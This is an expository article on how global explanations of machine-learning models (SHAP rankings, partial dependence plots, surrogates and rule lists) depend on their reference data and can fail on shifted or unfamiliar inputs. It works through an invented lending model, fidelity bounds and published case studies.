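# Global Explanations of AI Models on Unfamiliar Data: What They Support, How They Fail, and How to Monitor Them

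## What a global explanation is and which data it comes from

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output. A lender's model, for instance, takes facts about an applicant and returns a credit score. Many such models involve too many steps for a person to follow, and explainable AI tries to describe what they do in terms people can use. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input, such as "this applicant scored low mainly because of a short time in the current job". A global explanation is a short description of how the model behaves across a whole set of inputs, such as "income matters most, and higher income raises the score". Part of the appeal of global explanations is that they save work. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) point out in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that with local explanations alone, a data scientist has to validate every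 prediction separately.

To produce a global explanation, an analyst runs the model on a set of inputs, called the reference data, and summarises its outputs. The reference data is usually the training data or a validation set held back from training. The summary usually doesn't mention this data, so a result for a few thousand past applicants, for example, reads like a description of the model in general.

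### A lending model small enough to check

An invented example makes the gap visible. Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, income (z) and job tenure (t), each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Both follow the standard normal bell curve, and neither depends on the other. The model computes

score = 2z + t − 3·max(0, z − 3)

The last term is zero for incomes up to three standard deviations above average. Above that, it makes the score fall as income rises. An analyst who has the model's scores on a large sample but not its formula could reasonably write: "Score ≈ 2z + t. Income matters most, and higher income raises the score."

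This summary fits the reference data very well. Only about 0.13% of applicants have z above 3. The summary's average squared error is about 0.0018 and the variance of the model's scores is about 4.99, so R², the share of the variation in the scores that the summary reproduces, is about 0.9996.

Each of the three clauses in that summary rests on a different calculation, and the reference data enter each calculation in a different place.

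### "Income matters most": averaging SHAP values

Analysts often build a global ranking of features out of local explanations. The raw material is a feature attribution, a number for each input feature saying how much it moved one prediction up or down. The best-known version is the SHAP value, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the idea in words: reveal the features one at a time, record how the model's expected output changes as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For d features, the value of feature i is

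φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the group S arrives before i.

Computing v(S) is difficult because a model cannot run with inputs missing. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. The features in S keep the applicant's own values, and the remaining features take their values from a row of a background dataset. The model runs on this combined input for each background row, and v(S) is the average of the outputs.

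An applicant with income z = 1 and tenure t = −0.5 has a score of 1.5, and the average score in the reference data, used here as the background, is about 0. If income is revealed first, the expected score rises from 0 to 2, and tenure then lowers it to 1.5. If tenure is revealed first, the expected score falls from 0 to −0.5, and income again raises it by 2. The SHAP values are therefore +2 for income and −0.5 for tenure, which add up to the prediction minus the average. If the background is instead a set of applicants who all have z = 2 and have average tenure, the same applicant's SHAP value for income becomes −2, although the model and the applicant have not changed. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of what a SHAP value means, since a different background defines a different target.

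Explanations also vary by chance from one run to the next. By default, the independent masker in the SHAP software library keeps at most 100 background rows. Using 100 rows, Hwang and colleagues reran an explanation of one denied loan from a German credit dataset and got two lists of top-three features with no feature in common. They don't attribute all such variation to the background rows, because the estimator makes other random choices too.

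To get from local values to a global ranking, the analyst drops the signs and averages:

Iⱼ = (1/m) · Σ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for applicant i, and the sum runs over m applicants. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls these applicants the explanation sample. SHAP's *bar plot* also averages "over all the given samples", which the user supplies. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) states more generally that a global Shapley value is always relative to a distribution of inputs.

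In the lending model, the averages are about 1.6 for income and 0.8 for tenure. Each average is the feature's coefficient multiplied by its typical distance from the mean, so the ranking depends on both the model and how much the applicants differ. If the lender recomputes the averages for staff of a single employer, whose incomes have a standard deviation of only 0.4 around the mean, income's figure drops to about 0.64 and tenure ranks first, even though the model hasn't changed.

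Models trained on the same data can rank the importance of features differently, as a simulation in Li's *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) shows. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula in which credit utilization and past delinquencies have nearly equal true importance (25 and 24). A random forest trained on these data ranked utilization above delinquencies (24 to 22.4), while a convolutional network ranked delinquencies higher (25.4 to 22.6). Li reports low error for both models. A ranking therefore describes one trained model on one set of inputs and is weak evidence about what drives creditworthiness.

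The choice of background dataset often matters little. According to *RelShap* (2026), choosing between the training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect while their distributions stay aligned. The choice matters when the distribution of the background data has moved substantially away from that of the training data.

Averaging local explanations loses information. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, call the resulting rankings "makeshift" because local methods were not designed to give a global view. In a model of mortality risk covering 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues found that some medical measurements had low global importance but mattered enormously for the few individuals with extreme values. The rankings also omit the direction of a feature's effect. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that enters a model only through its square, so that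 very low and very high values both push the output up. Such a feature can rank first even though its best-fitting straight line has a slope of zero.

### "Higher income raises the score": partial dependence

The direction of a feature's effect usually comes from a partial dependence plot. To plot the effect of income, we set every reference applicant's income to the same value, leave their other features unchanged, run the model on all of them and average the outputs. Repeating this for a grid of incomes gives the curve.

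For the lending model, the true curve is 2z − 3·max(0, z − 3) plus the average tenure, so it falls at high incomes, above z = 3. By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence*, a standard tool for computing these curves, uses a grid from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the data supplied, here about z = −1.64 to z = 1.64, so the analyst sees only a straight line with slope 2.

The data thus determine where the curve begins and ends, and supply the rows to average over. The range and the rows can come from different datasets. For several tree-based models, scikit-learn by default uses a faster method that averages over the training data, whatever dataset the user passes in. Someone who passes in this year's applicants to see how the curve has changed may get a curve that spans the new applicants' range but is still averaged over the training data.

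Overwriting one feature also creates applicants who are very unlikely to exist, such as a person with a top salary and no work history. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) notes that when features depend on each other, the plot reflects the model's behaviour on implausible combinations. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid this by keeping every evaluation close to a real applicant. The analyst divides income into intervals and, for the applicants in each one, computes how the model's output changes as their income moves from the bottom of the interval to the top. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. However, each interval contains few applicants, and Heiß and colleagues found ALE especially sensitive to sample size.

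They also compared drawing these curves from training data with drawing them from held-out data, a choice practitioners argue about. In their simulations, the bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger sample mattered more. Both datasets came from the same distribution, so this finding doesn't extend to applicants from somewhere else.

### "Score ≈ 2z + t": surrogates and rule lists

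The remaining clause is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one and read as its explanation. Its training labels are the complex model's outputs rather than the true outcomes. A linear regression of the lending model's scores on z and t gives a coefficient of about 1.996 for income, which rounds to 2, and 1 for tenure. Kim and colleagues build their φ-table this way. They pick the top features by SHAP importance, fit a linear surrogate to the model's output, and report the surrogate's R² beside the coefficients.

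A surrogate can also be a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues fit a smooth probability distribution to the training inputs, then grow the tree one branch at a time. At each step they draw artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions along a branch, label them with the complex model, and choose the split that best separates the labels. Because they can draw unlimited artificial inputs, the tree overfits less than one grown on the original rows. But these inputs still come from a distribution fitted to the training set, so drawing more of them only shows in more detail how the model behaves on data like the training data.

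A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first matching rule determines the output: if income is above 1, score high; otherwise, if tenure is above 1, score medium; and so on. Each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched, and readers lose track of this. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with machine-learning training about explanations of a model that predicts diabetes risk. On a question that required working out which lines of a rule list applied to a group of patients, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about a decision tree.

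The same work shows how reference data can affect which features an explanation mentions. The researchers trained separate diabetes models on patients from two healthcare providers. One provider had recorded "impaired fasting glucose" for 10% of its patients, and the diagnosis appeared in the explanation of that provider's model. The other had recorded it for 1% of its patients, and the explanation of its model never mentioned it. Someone who read only the second explanation could not tell how the model treats patients with this diagnosis.

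### Fidelity, and the inputs behind the number

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's on a stated set of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which is how closely predictions match the truth. In one of Bastani and colleagues' tests, on prostate cancer data, a random forest predicted the true outcomes only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.749 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The tree extracted from the forest matched the forest's predictions fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.900.

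The words "on a stated set of inputs" matter in that definition because the same surrogate can receive different fidelity scores under different evaluation distributions, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports. In one experiment, a local surrogate showed markedly less skill close to the input it was meant to explain than across the whole surrounding neighbourhood. The neighbourhood-wide score was correct for the neighbourhood, but it was not evidence about a smaller region inside it. Likewise, the lending summary's 0.9996 is an average over a population in which 99.87% of applicants have z at or below 3, and even a tight confidence bound around it would apply only to that average.

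*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation relative to a set of inputs. A simple candidate T explains a model f on a region A of possible inputs if its error in matching f on A is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error any candidate achieves there, and its complexity (the number of rules, say) is below a threshold κ. The explanation is local when A is a ball around one input and global when A is a "task-relevant region", such as the inputs on which people intend to use the model. Read strictly, the error condition requires only that T be close to the best candidate, which may itself match f poorly, so the explanation still has to be reported with its fidelity.

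In practice, people often leave the region unstated. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes the global aim as capturing a model's behaviour "across the entire input space", but it maximises an average over an input distribution. It also warns that an explanation tailored to sparse data may miss the model's true logic. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) says more explicitly that a fixed dataset serves as a practical proxy for the true distribution. How good the proxy is depends on whether later inputs resemble the dataset.

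Some mismatch between an explanation and its model is nearly unavoidable. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. That seems a little too strong as a general claim, because a needlessly complex model may compute something simple. But it holds for any summary that, like the lending summary, leaves out a term the model uses.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and two kinds of shift

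An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the reference data, even if each of its values looks ordinary by itself. In a town where pay rises with years of service, high incomes and short tenures are each normal, but an applicant with both may be a newcomer from a population the lender has never scored. An input can also be rare without being out-of-distribution. An applicant with z = 3.2 from the lender's usual population is unusual, but the reference data include a few such people.

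When a change affects a whole stream of inputs, it matters whether it is a covariate shift or a concept shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and true outcomes stays the same, as when the lender opens a branch in a rich district and many more applicants have very high incomes. Bastani and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any difference between training and test distributions. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a recession hits and long tenure no longer predicts repayment as well as it did.

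Concept shift and covariate shift affect a global explanation differently because the explanation describes the model, not the borrowers. After a pure concept shift, the same kinds of applicants arrive and the model's formula is unchanged, so the summary still fits the model with an R² of 0.9996, even though the model's scores now predict repayment less accurately. Covariate shift can make the summary fit the model poorly even when the model's formula and the borrowers' behaviour stay the same, because more applicants fall in a region that had little influence on the summary when the analyst computed it.

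The sentence "higher income raises the score" can mean two things. It can describe an observed regularity, a pattern that held in the reference data with a measurable rate of exceptions. It can also claim that scores will rise with income on inputs nobody has checked. To make that claim a deployment guarantee, someone would have to show that it holds for every input the deployed model will meet, or for a stated share of them. The 0.9996 supports the first reading but is not evidence about a pool of applicants unlike the reference data. Anyone who can run the model on those applicants can observe its behaviour now, though they can't yet observe how the borrowers will behave.

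## What a fidelity score on held-out data supports

Suppose the lender approves every applicant whose score clears a cutoff, and an analyst writes a short rule list to imitate these decisions. On 1,000 held-out applicants, the rule list and the model agree 950 times, so the analyst reports "95% fidelity". This figure comes from one batch of applicants, so anyone applying it to others needs to know which population it describes and how far off it might be.

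*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) uses *fidelity* for the count of agreements between an explanation and a model on a particular set of examples, and *probabilistic fidelity* for the probability that the two agree on an example drawn from a stated distribution. The analyst has measured fidelity, but nearly every use of the rule list depends on probabilistic fidelity.

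### Putting an error bar on 95%

Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. It limits how far the average of n independent values, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from the true average. Score each applicant 1 if the rule list agrees with the model and 0 if it doesn't. Write F̂ for the measured fidelity and F for the probabilistic fidelity. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F ≥ F̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

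For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/2000), or about 0.039, so F is at least about 91.1% with 95% confidence. This means that if many analysts each drew their own 1,000 applicants, at least 95% of them would compute a true lower bound.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the two-sided version, which limits the error in both directions and puts the lower end at 90.7%. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, so its bounds are conservative. When every case is either a match or a mismatch, an exact binomial calculation raises the one-sided bound to about 93.7%. More data also narrows the margin, but slowly. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a one-sided margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 applicants.

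All of this assumes that the 1,000 applicants had no influence on the explanation. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that an explanation learned from a finite sample can overfit it. They bound the explanation's error on unseen data from the same distribution by its error on the sample plus a penalty for complexity. Held-out applicants avoid this problem only until somebody uses them to choose between explanations. If the analyst drafts 20 rule lists and keeps whichever scores best on the same 1,000 applicants, one of Asiaee's remedies is to divide δ by 20. A winning score of 95% then supports a lower bound of only 89.5%.

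Checking the running result after every applicant and stopping when it looks good can also mislead. A Hoeffding bound that stays valid under this repeated checking gives about 85.7% at the thousandth applicant. Asiaee also describes a bound that tightens when the results vary little. It needed 10 to 30 times fewer test cases in the paper's experiments.

### When no exception turns up

Sometimes a test finds no exceptions at all. If the true exception rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

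(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 1,000 held-out cases contain no exceptions, the exception rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 in a million decisions. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about three million cases with no exceptions.

In the lending model, "higher income raises the score" is wrong for applicants with z above 3, about 1,350 in a million. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 26% chance (0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them, so a sample with no exceptions doesn't show that the explanation always holds.

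The lending model's exceptions are also all in one region, which a single fidelity score can't show. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* expresses overall disagreement as the average of the disagreement in each region, weighted by the region's share of the test inputs. An overall disagreement of 5% could therefore be spread evenly across regions, or the rule list could be wrong about every applicant in a group that makes up 5% of the test inputs.

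### What survives when the inputs change

Both the Hoeffding bound and the rule of three assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much can depend on this assumption. The model was a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the explanation was a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the internal values in both networks for values from another image, then compared the networks' answers. The same two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

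Part of the guarantee survives if we can limit how much the inputs change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the reference population and q(x) its probability in deployment. Let e(x) be 1 where the explanation and the model disagree and 0 elsewhere. If no input becomes more than M times as likely, then q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every x, and

new disagreement = Σ q(x)·e(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x)·e(x) = M × old disagreement

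The rule list disagrees with the model on at most 8.9% of cases in the reference population, so with M = 3 it disagrees on at most about 27% in deployment, and its fidelity there is at least about 73%. Once M passes about 11, the bound on disagreement exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

The same inequality applies to a group within the reference population. If the group makes up a share s of the population, restricting to it makes each member 1/s times as likely, so M = 1/s. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, derive a bound of this kind for linear explanations of single cases described by yes/no features. They draw test inputs around the explained case, with a parameter σ that sets how closely the inputs cluster. But they want the explanation to show how the model treats inputs to which the linear formula gives the same value as it gives the explained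 case. For an explanation with k features, the error among those inputs is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the average error. With five features, this factor is 32 when σ = 0, which makes all inputs equally likely, and about 1.28 when σ = 3.

Some ordinary shifts have no finite M. Suppose a new branch attracts applicants whose incomes follow the same bell curve, moved up by one standard deviation. The ratio q/p is then e^(z − 1/2), which grows without limit as income rises. The share of applicants above z = 3 rises nearly 17-fold, from 0.135% to 2.28%. A lender can still get a bound by choosing a cap on the ratio, applying the M-fold rule below the cap, and counting every applicant above it as an exception. After a clean sample of 1,000, a cap of 14 gives a bound of 5.8%, which is 14 × 0.3% for the applicants below the cap plus 1.6% for those above. This is well above the true rate of 2.28%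 but could still be useful.

This calculation needs the density ratio q/p, and an estimate of it may be poor. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) illustrate this with a wine-quality dataset in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*. They tuned prediction intervals on white wines to contain the true value 90% of the time, then applied them to red wines. Coverage fell below 90%, even when the intervals were corrected with an estimated density ratio. Guarding against every shift up to a given size produced extremely wide intervals. The method that reached 90% without excessive width assumed only that the estimated ratio correctly ranks inputs by how much rarer or more common they become.

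Their problem involves true outcomes, which are often unavailable for a new population. Fidelity is easier to measure because it needs only the model's outputs. Once the branch opens, the lender can run the model and the rule list on the new applicants and count the disagreements, so the density-ratio bound is mainly useful before then.

### Inputs the reference data never included

If some deployed inputs come from a region where the reference data has no mass, no value of M is large enough. Two models could agree on every possible reference applicant and differ on everyone else, and the analyst would still write the same rule list for both and record the same 950 matches.

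Chen and Xia (2025) make the corresponding point about true outcomes in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The source data do not determine how inputs relate to outcomes outside the region they cover, so nobody can use them to estimate an average there. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that when the source data lack sufficient support, it may be impossible to estimate a model's error on the target population consistently without added assumptions.

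Suppose 10% of deployed applicants come from such a region and the other 90% still follow the reference distribution. The guaranteed fidelity is then

0.9 × 91.1% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 82%

The zero is a worst case. The rule list may well match the model on many of the new applicants, but the test on the old applicants provides no evidence that it does.

With many features, gaps like this are hard to avoid. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* notes that in high dimensions a dataset covers only a negligible fraction of the input space. Twenty features with ten values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, and a million records cover at most one in 10¹⁴ of them. The deployed model will never receive most of those combinations, so the share of deployed inputs that fall in a gap matters more than the number of gaps.

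The design of a test can also leave gaps. Ozaki and colleagues extracted decision trees that predict whether a language model will fill a blank with "he" or "she". Their template allows 360 sentences, which combine five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations. Teaching is not one of the eight, so a fidelity score for these trees does not measure how well they match the model on sentences about teachers.

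### The argument from regularity to guarantee

Written out in full, the argument from the analyst's count to a claim about deployment looks like this:

- **P1:** The rule list matched the model on 950 of 1,000 test applicants.
- **P2:** The analyst picked those applicants at random from the reference population and didn't use them to write or choose the rule list.
- **P3:** The lender deploys the same model that the analyst tested.
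- **P4:** Deployed applicants come from the same distribution as the reference population.
- **Conclusion:** With 95% confidence, the rule list matches the model on at least 91.1% of deployed applicants.

P1 and P2 are enough to support the observed regularity that the rule list matches the model on at least 91.1% of the reference population. The lender can check P3 by comparing version numbers. P4 is the premise that fails when the inputs shift. It is about future applicants, and the analyst would have counted 950 matches whether it was true or false.

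Even if P4 is true, it doesn't follow that the rule list is right about a particular applicant, because the exceptions may be concentrated among applicants of that kind. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, distinguishes expected error, the average over a distribution, from worst-case error, the largest error on any input. A limit on worst-case error also limits expected error, but a limit on expected error can still allow large errors on some inputs.

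Rao also proves that an explanation significantly simpler than its model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, so a needlessly complex model that computes a simple function counts as simple and is not a counterexample. The remaining questions are which inputs the explanation gets wrong and how often they occur in deployment.

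Some surrogates match their model on every input in a domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts methods that require this with fidelity on a finite set of points. Such a surrogate may be easier to read than the original, but by Rao's measure it is no simpler over that domain. Establishing the match requires a proof, however many random tests the surrogate passes.

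### "All empirical science generalises from samples"

One could object that this standard is too strict. Drug trials enrol volunteers, and doctors then prescribe the drug to other people. If doubts about P4 were enough to rule out relying on an explanation, they would seem to rule out relying on drug trials too.

Nobody should demand certainty from explanations of AI systems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should be treated as ordinary statistical inferences from finite observations, with stated assumptions and measures of uncertainty. But scientists rarely extrapolate from a sample alone. Doctors expect a drug that worked in one city to work in another partly because they know something about how it acts on the body and have reason to think bodies in both cities are alike in that respect.

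We usually have much less of this background knowledge about a trained model. Training fits the model to the training data and may constrain its behaviour elsewhere very little. Li and colleagues note that models can be highly unpredictable when they extrapolate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations can fit the observed data equally well and still diverge arbitrarily on unseen data, so a good fit doesn't make up for the missing knowledge. The paper also describes methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

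Generalising beyond the reference data needs extra support, most directly from a test in the new region. The lender can run the model now on 1,000 made-up applicants with incomes between three and five standard deviations above average, whereas a drug researcher has to wait to treat next year's patients. The lending summary would fail this test. Made-up inputs must be realistic, however. When *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* added random noise to real census records, about 73% of the resulting records broke physical constraints, such as the rule that capital gains can't be negative.

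Another kind of support is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the lender knows that moving income by one standard deviation never changes the lending model's score by more than 2 points. The summary 2z + t also changes by 2 points per standard deviation, so the gap between them can grow by at most 4 points per standard deviation. The gap is zero at z = 3, so it is at most 0.8 at z = 3.2, where the actual gap is 0.6. At z = 5 the limit is 8 points, which is too loose to be much use. Chen and Xia use this type of assumption to get an error bound that still holds where the old and new inputs don't overlap.

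Sometimes people know how the old and new inputs are related. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that bounds based on density ratios are often too pessimistic for this reason. A suitable assumption linking two populations may make it possible to generalise from one to the other even if they share no inputs. The lender might know, for example, that a new branch records income in a different currency but is otherwise like the old ones. After conversion, its applicants would fall within the tested range. How much this helps depends on the strength of the evidence for the link.

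### A template for the scope

Asiaee's reporting checklist asks researchers to state the input distribution, the kind of test and the score, to give an interval, and to say whether they picked the result from many candidates. An explanation that people will use in deployment also needs dates, a model version and a list of what nobody tested. For the summary "score ≈ 2z + t", the lender's entry might look like this, with invented figures:

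| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 2z + t is within 0.1 of the model's score |
| Model | Version 4.2 only; test again after any retraining |
| Data | 1,000 held-out applications, picked at random from those received by existing branches |
| Dates | January to June 2026 |
| Ranges | Income from 3.1 standard deviations below average to 2.9 above; tenure from 3.0 below to 3.2 above |
| Exception rate | 0 in 1,000, so at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, for applicants from the same population |
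| Selection | One summary, tested once, with no changes after the test |
| Untested regions | Incomes above 2.9; very high income combined with very short tenure; applicants from new branches |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because ranges for single features don't show which combinations are missing. A group with few test cases should have its own exception rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants were self-employed and none was an exception, the rate among self-employed applicants could still be as high as 14%.

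## How unfamiliar inputs contradict the summary

A summary is more likely to fail in some untested regions than in others. It can fail for at least four reasons: the reference data may contain too few examples of some kind, two features may be correlated in that data, past decisions may have shaped it, and some explanation methods run the model on inputs unlike the reference data. An analyst can look for a sign of each problem before deployment.

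### Too few examples

"Higher income raises the score" is false in the lending model when z is above 3. In that range, each extra standard deviation of income adds 2 points through the first term and removes 3 through the last, so the slope is −1. For an applicant with average tenure, raising z from 5 to 6 lowers the score from 4 to 3, which is the same score as at z = 1.5. The summary 2z + t rises from 10 to 12 over the same change. This is a contradiction, meaning that the model does something its global explanation, read as a general claim, rules out.

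Training usually minimises the average error over the training rows, so a region with few rows has little influence on the result. Among 10,000 of the lender's usual applicants, about 13 have z above 3, and almost certainly none has z above 5. A few defaults among those 13 could bend the curve down, and the model might then extend the bend to incomes that no training applicant had.

How a model behaves beyond its data depends largely on the type of model. A decision tree gives every input in a leaf the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf, so its predictions stay constant beyond the range of the training data. Neural networks are less predictable. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained 100 small networks on data from one simple formula, and predictions varied much more from network to network in regions without data.

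*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so people can read it directly. Its curve for age drops above 100, but the researchers suspect the drop isn't real because very few patients were 95 or older. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a value of 0, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model still produces a number for a rate of 80. If a hospital began to record everyone's heart rate, most of its patients would probably fall in this range.

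A low count of reference rows indicates thin data, and Caruana and colleagues recommend showing a histogram of the data with each curve. They also trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars from the spread of the results. Wide bars are stronger evidence of a problem than narrow bars are of safety, because models of the same type can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

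### Features that move together

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are perfectly correlated in the reference data. The model outputs 1 when x2 ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The explanation is "the output is 1 when x1 ≥ 0". If the two inputs are equal in the reference data, the explanation matches the model on every reference input, so its fidelity is 100%, even though the model never uses x1.

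Now suppose the features become independent, each still symmetric about zero. The explanation and the model agree only when both features fall on the same side of zero:

F = P(x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0) + P(x1 < 0 and x2 < 0) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 50%

A coin toss would match the model as often as the summary does. Each feature's individual distribution may be unchanged, so an analyst who checked the features one at a time might find nothing wrong.

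Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero with correlation ρ, the fidelity is

F = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives a fidelity of 95.5% for ρ = 0.99, 85.6% for ρ = 0.9 and 66.7% for ρ = 0.5. If the correlation reverses to −1, fidelity drops to zero. In the town where pay rises with years of service, a surrogate based on income could closely match a model that uses only job tenure, but it would stop matching closely once well-paid newcomers started to apply.

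Lakkaraju and colleagues also built explanations from real bail records in one US state and tested them on records from another. The fidelity of explanations from MUSE, a method that produces rule-based global explanations, fell from 75% to 59%. Their own method, ROPE, fits explanations to perturbed inputs and lost much less fidelity. Two states differ in many ways, so the bail result doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, but MUSE's fidelity also dropped in a simulation in which only the correlations changed.

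The analyst can check for this problem in advance by fitting a second surrogate without the feature the first one relies on. If fidelity barely changes, the reference data can't show which feature the model uses, but running the model on inputs where the features differ often can. With x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the model outputs 0 and the explanation predicts 1, so a single query exposes the mistake. The result applies only to the model tested, because networks trained on the same or similar data can develop different internal mechanisms, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*.

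### Patterns left by past practice

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One system learned readable rules from the data, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the project's doctors thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data.

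The rule was therefore a correct observed regularity, and it would have become dangerous once a hospital acted on it. Let a be the share of asthma patients who receive intensive care. Then

death rate with asthma = a · (rate with intensive care) + (1 − a) · (rate without it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 95%, and that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% without it. Their overall death rate is then 6%, well below the 10.86% for all patients in Caruana and colleagues' dataset. A model trained on these data would rate asthma patients as low-risk, and a hospital that followed it would send many of them home. If a fell to 10%, their death rate would rise to 23%, but the model would still predict 6%.

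This is a concept shift that the deployment would cause. Intensive care is not among the dataset's 46 features, so the patients' recorded features could look the same as before. Comparing new inputs with old ones therefore wouldn't reveal the change. A held-out test wouldn't reveal it either, since the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern and couldn't tell what else they had learned. It chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct the mistake by changing one weight. About two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern from one of the project's datasets. It also lowered the predicted risk for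 patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect are also explained by early or aggressive care.

We can look for such patterns in advance by asking, for each important feature, whether people saw it and acted on it before the outcome occurred, and whether using the model will change how they act. An effect in a surprising direction is a good reason to ask, but special treatment can also shrink an effect without reversing it, so the effect still looks plausible. For example, if a lender has always required a guarantor from applicants with a past default, its records will make past defaults look less risky than they are for applicants without a guarantor.

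### Explanation methods that invent their own inputs

An explanation can also go wrong because the method that produced it ran the model on unrealistic inputs. Permutation importance is a common example. To measure how much a model relies on feature j, the analyst shuffles that feature's values among the rows, runs the model again and records how much its error grows:

importance of j = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

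Here yᵢ is the true outcome for row i, f is the model and L measures the error of a prediction. Shuffling leaves the distribution of feature j unchanged but breaks its link with the other features. Hooker and Mentch note that in a medical model with both sex and pregnancy as features, shuffling pregnancy creates rows for pregnant men, and the model's predictions for those rows count towards the score.

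One test of the effect used a formula with ten features, where the correct ranking is known. Features x1 to x5 all have a coefficient of 1, and x9 has a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked both above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. The ranking was still correct for linear models, because they had the same form as the true formula and extrapolated correctly.

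A simpler case shows how this happens in a forest. Suppose the outcome depends only on x1, and x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1 and nearly equal in the data. If a row has both features at 0.1 and we change x2 to 0.9, the new point is far from all the training data. Some trees place it in a leaf with rows where both features are low, and others place it in a leaf with rows where both are high. The forest's average prediction therefore rises, and x2 appears to matter. The forest really does respond to x2, but this has almost no effect on realistic inputs. A 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, describes the problem in its title with the phrase "unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation."

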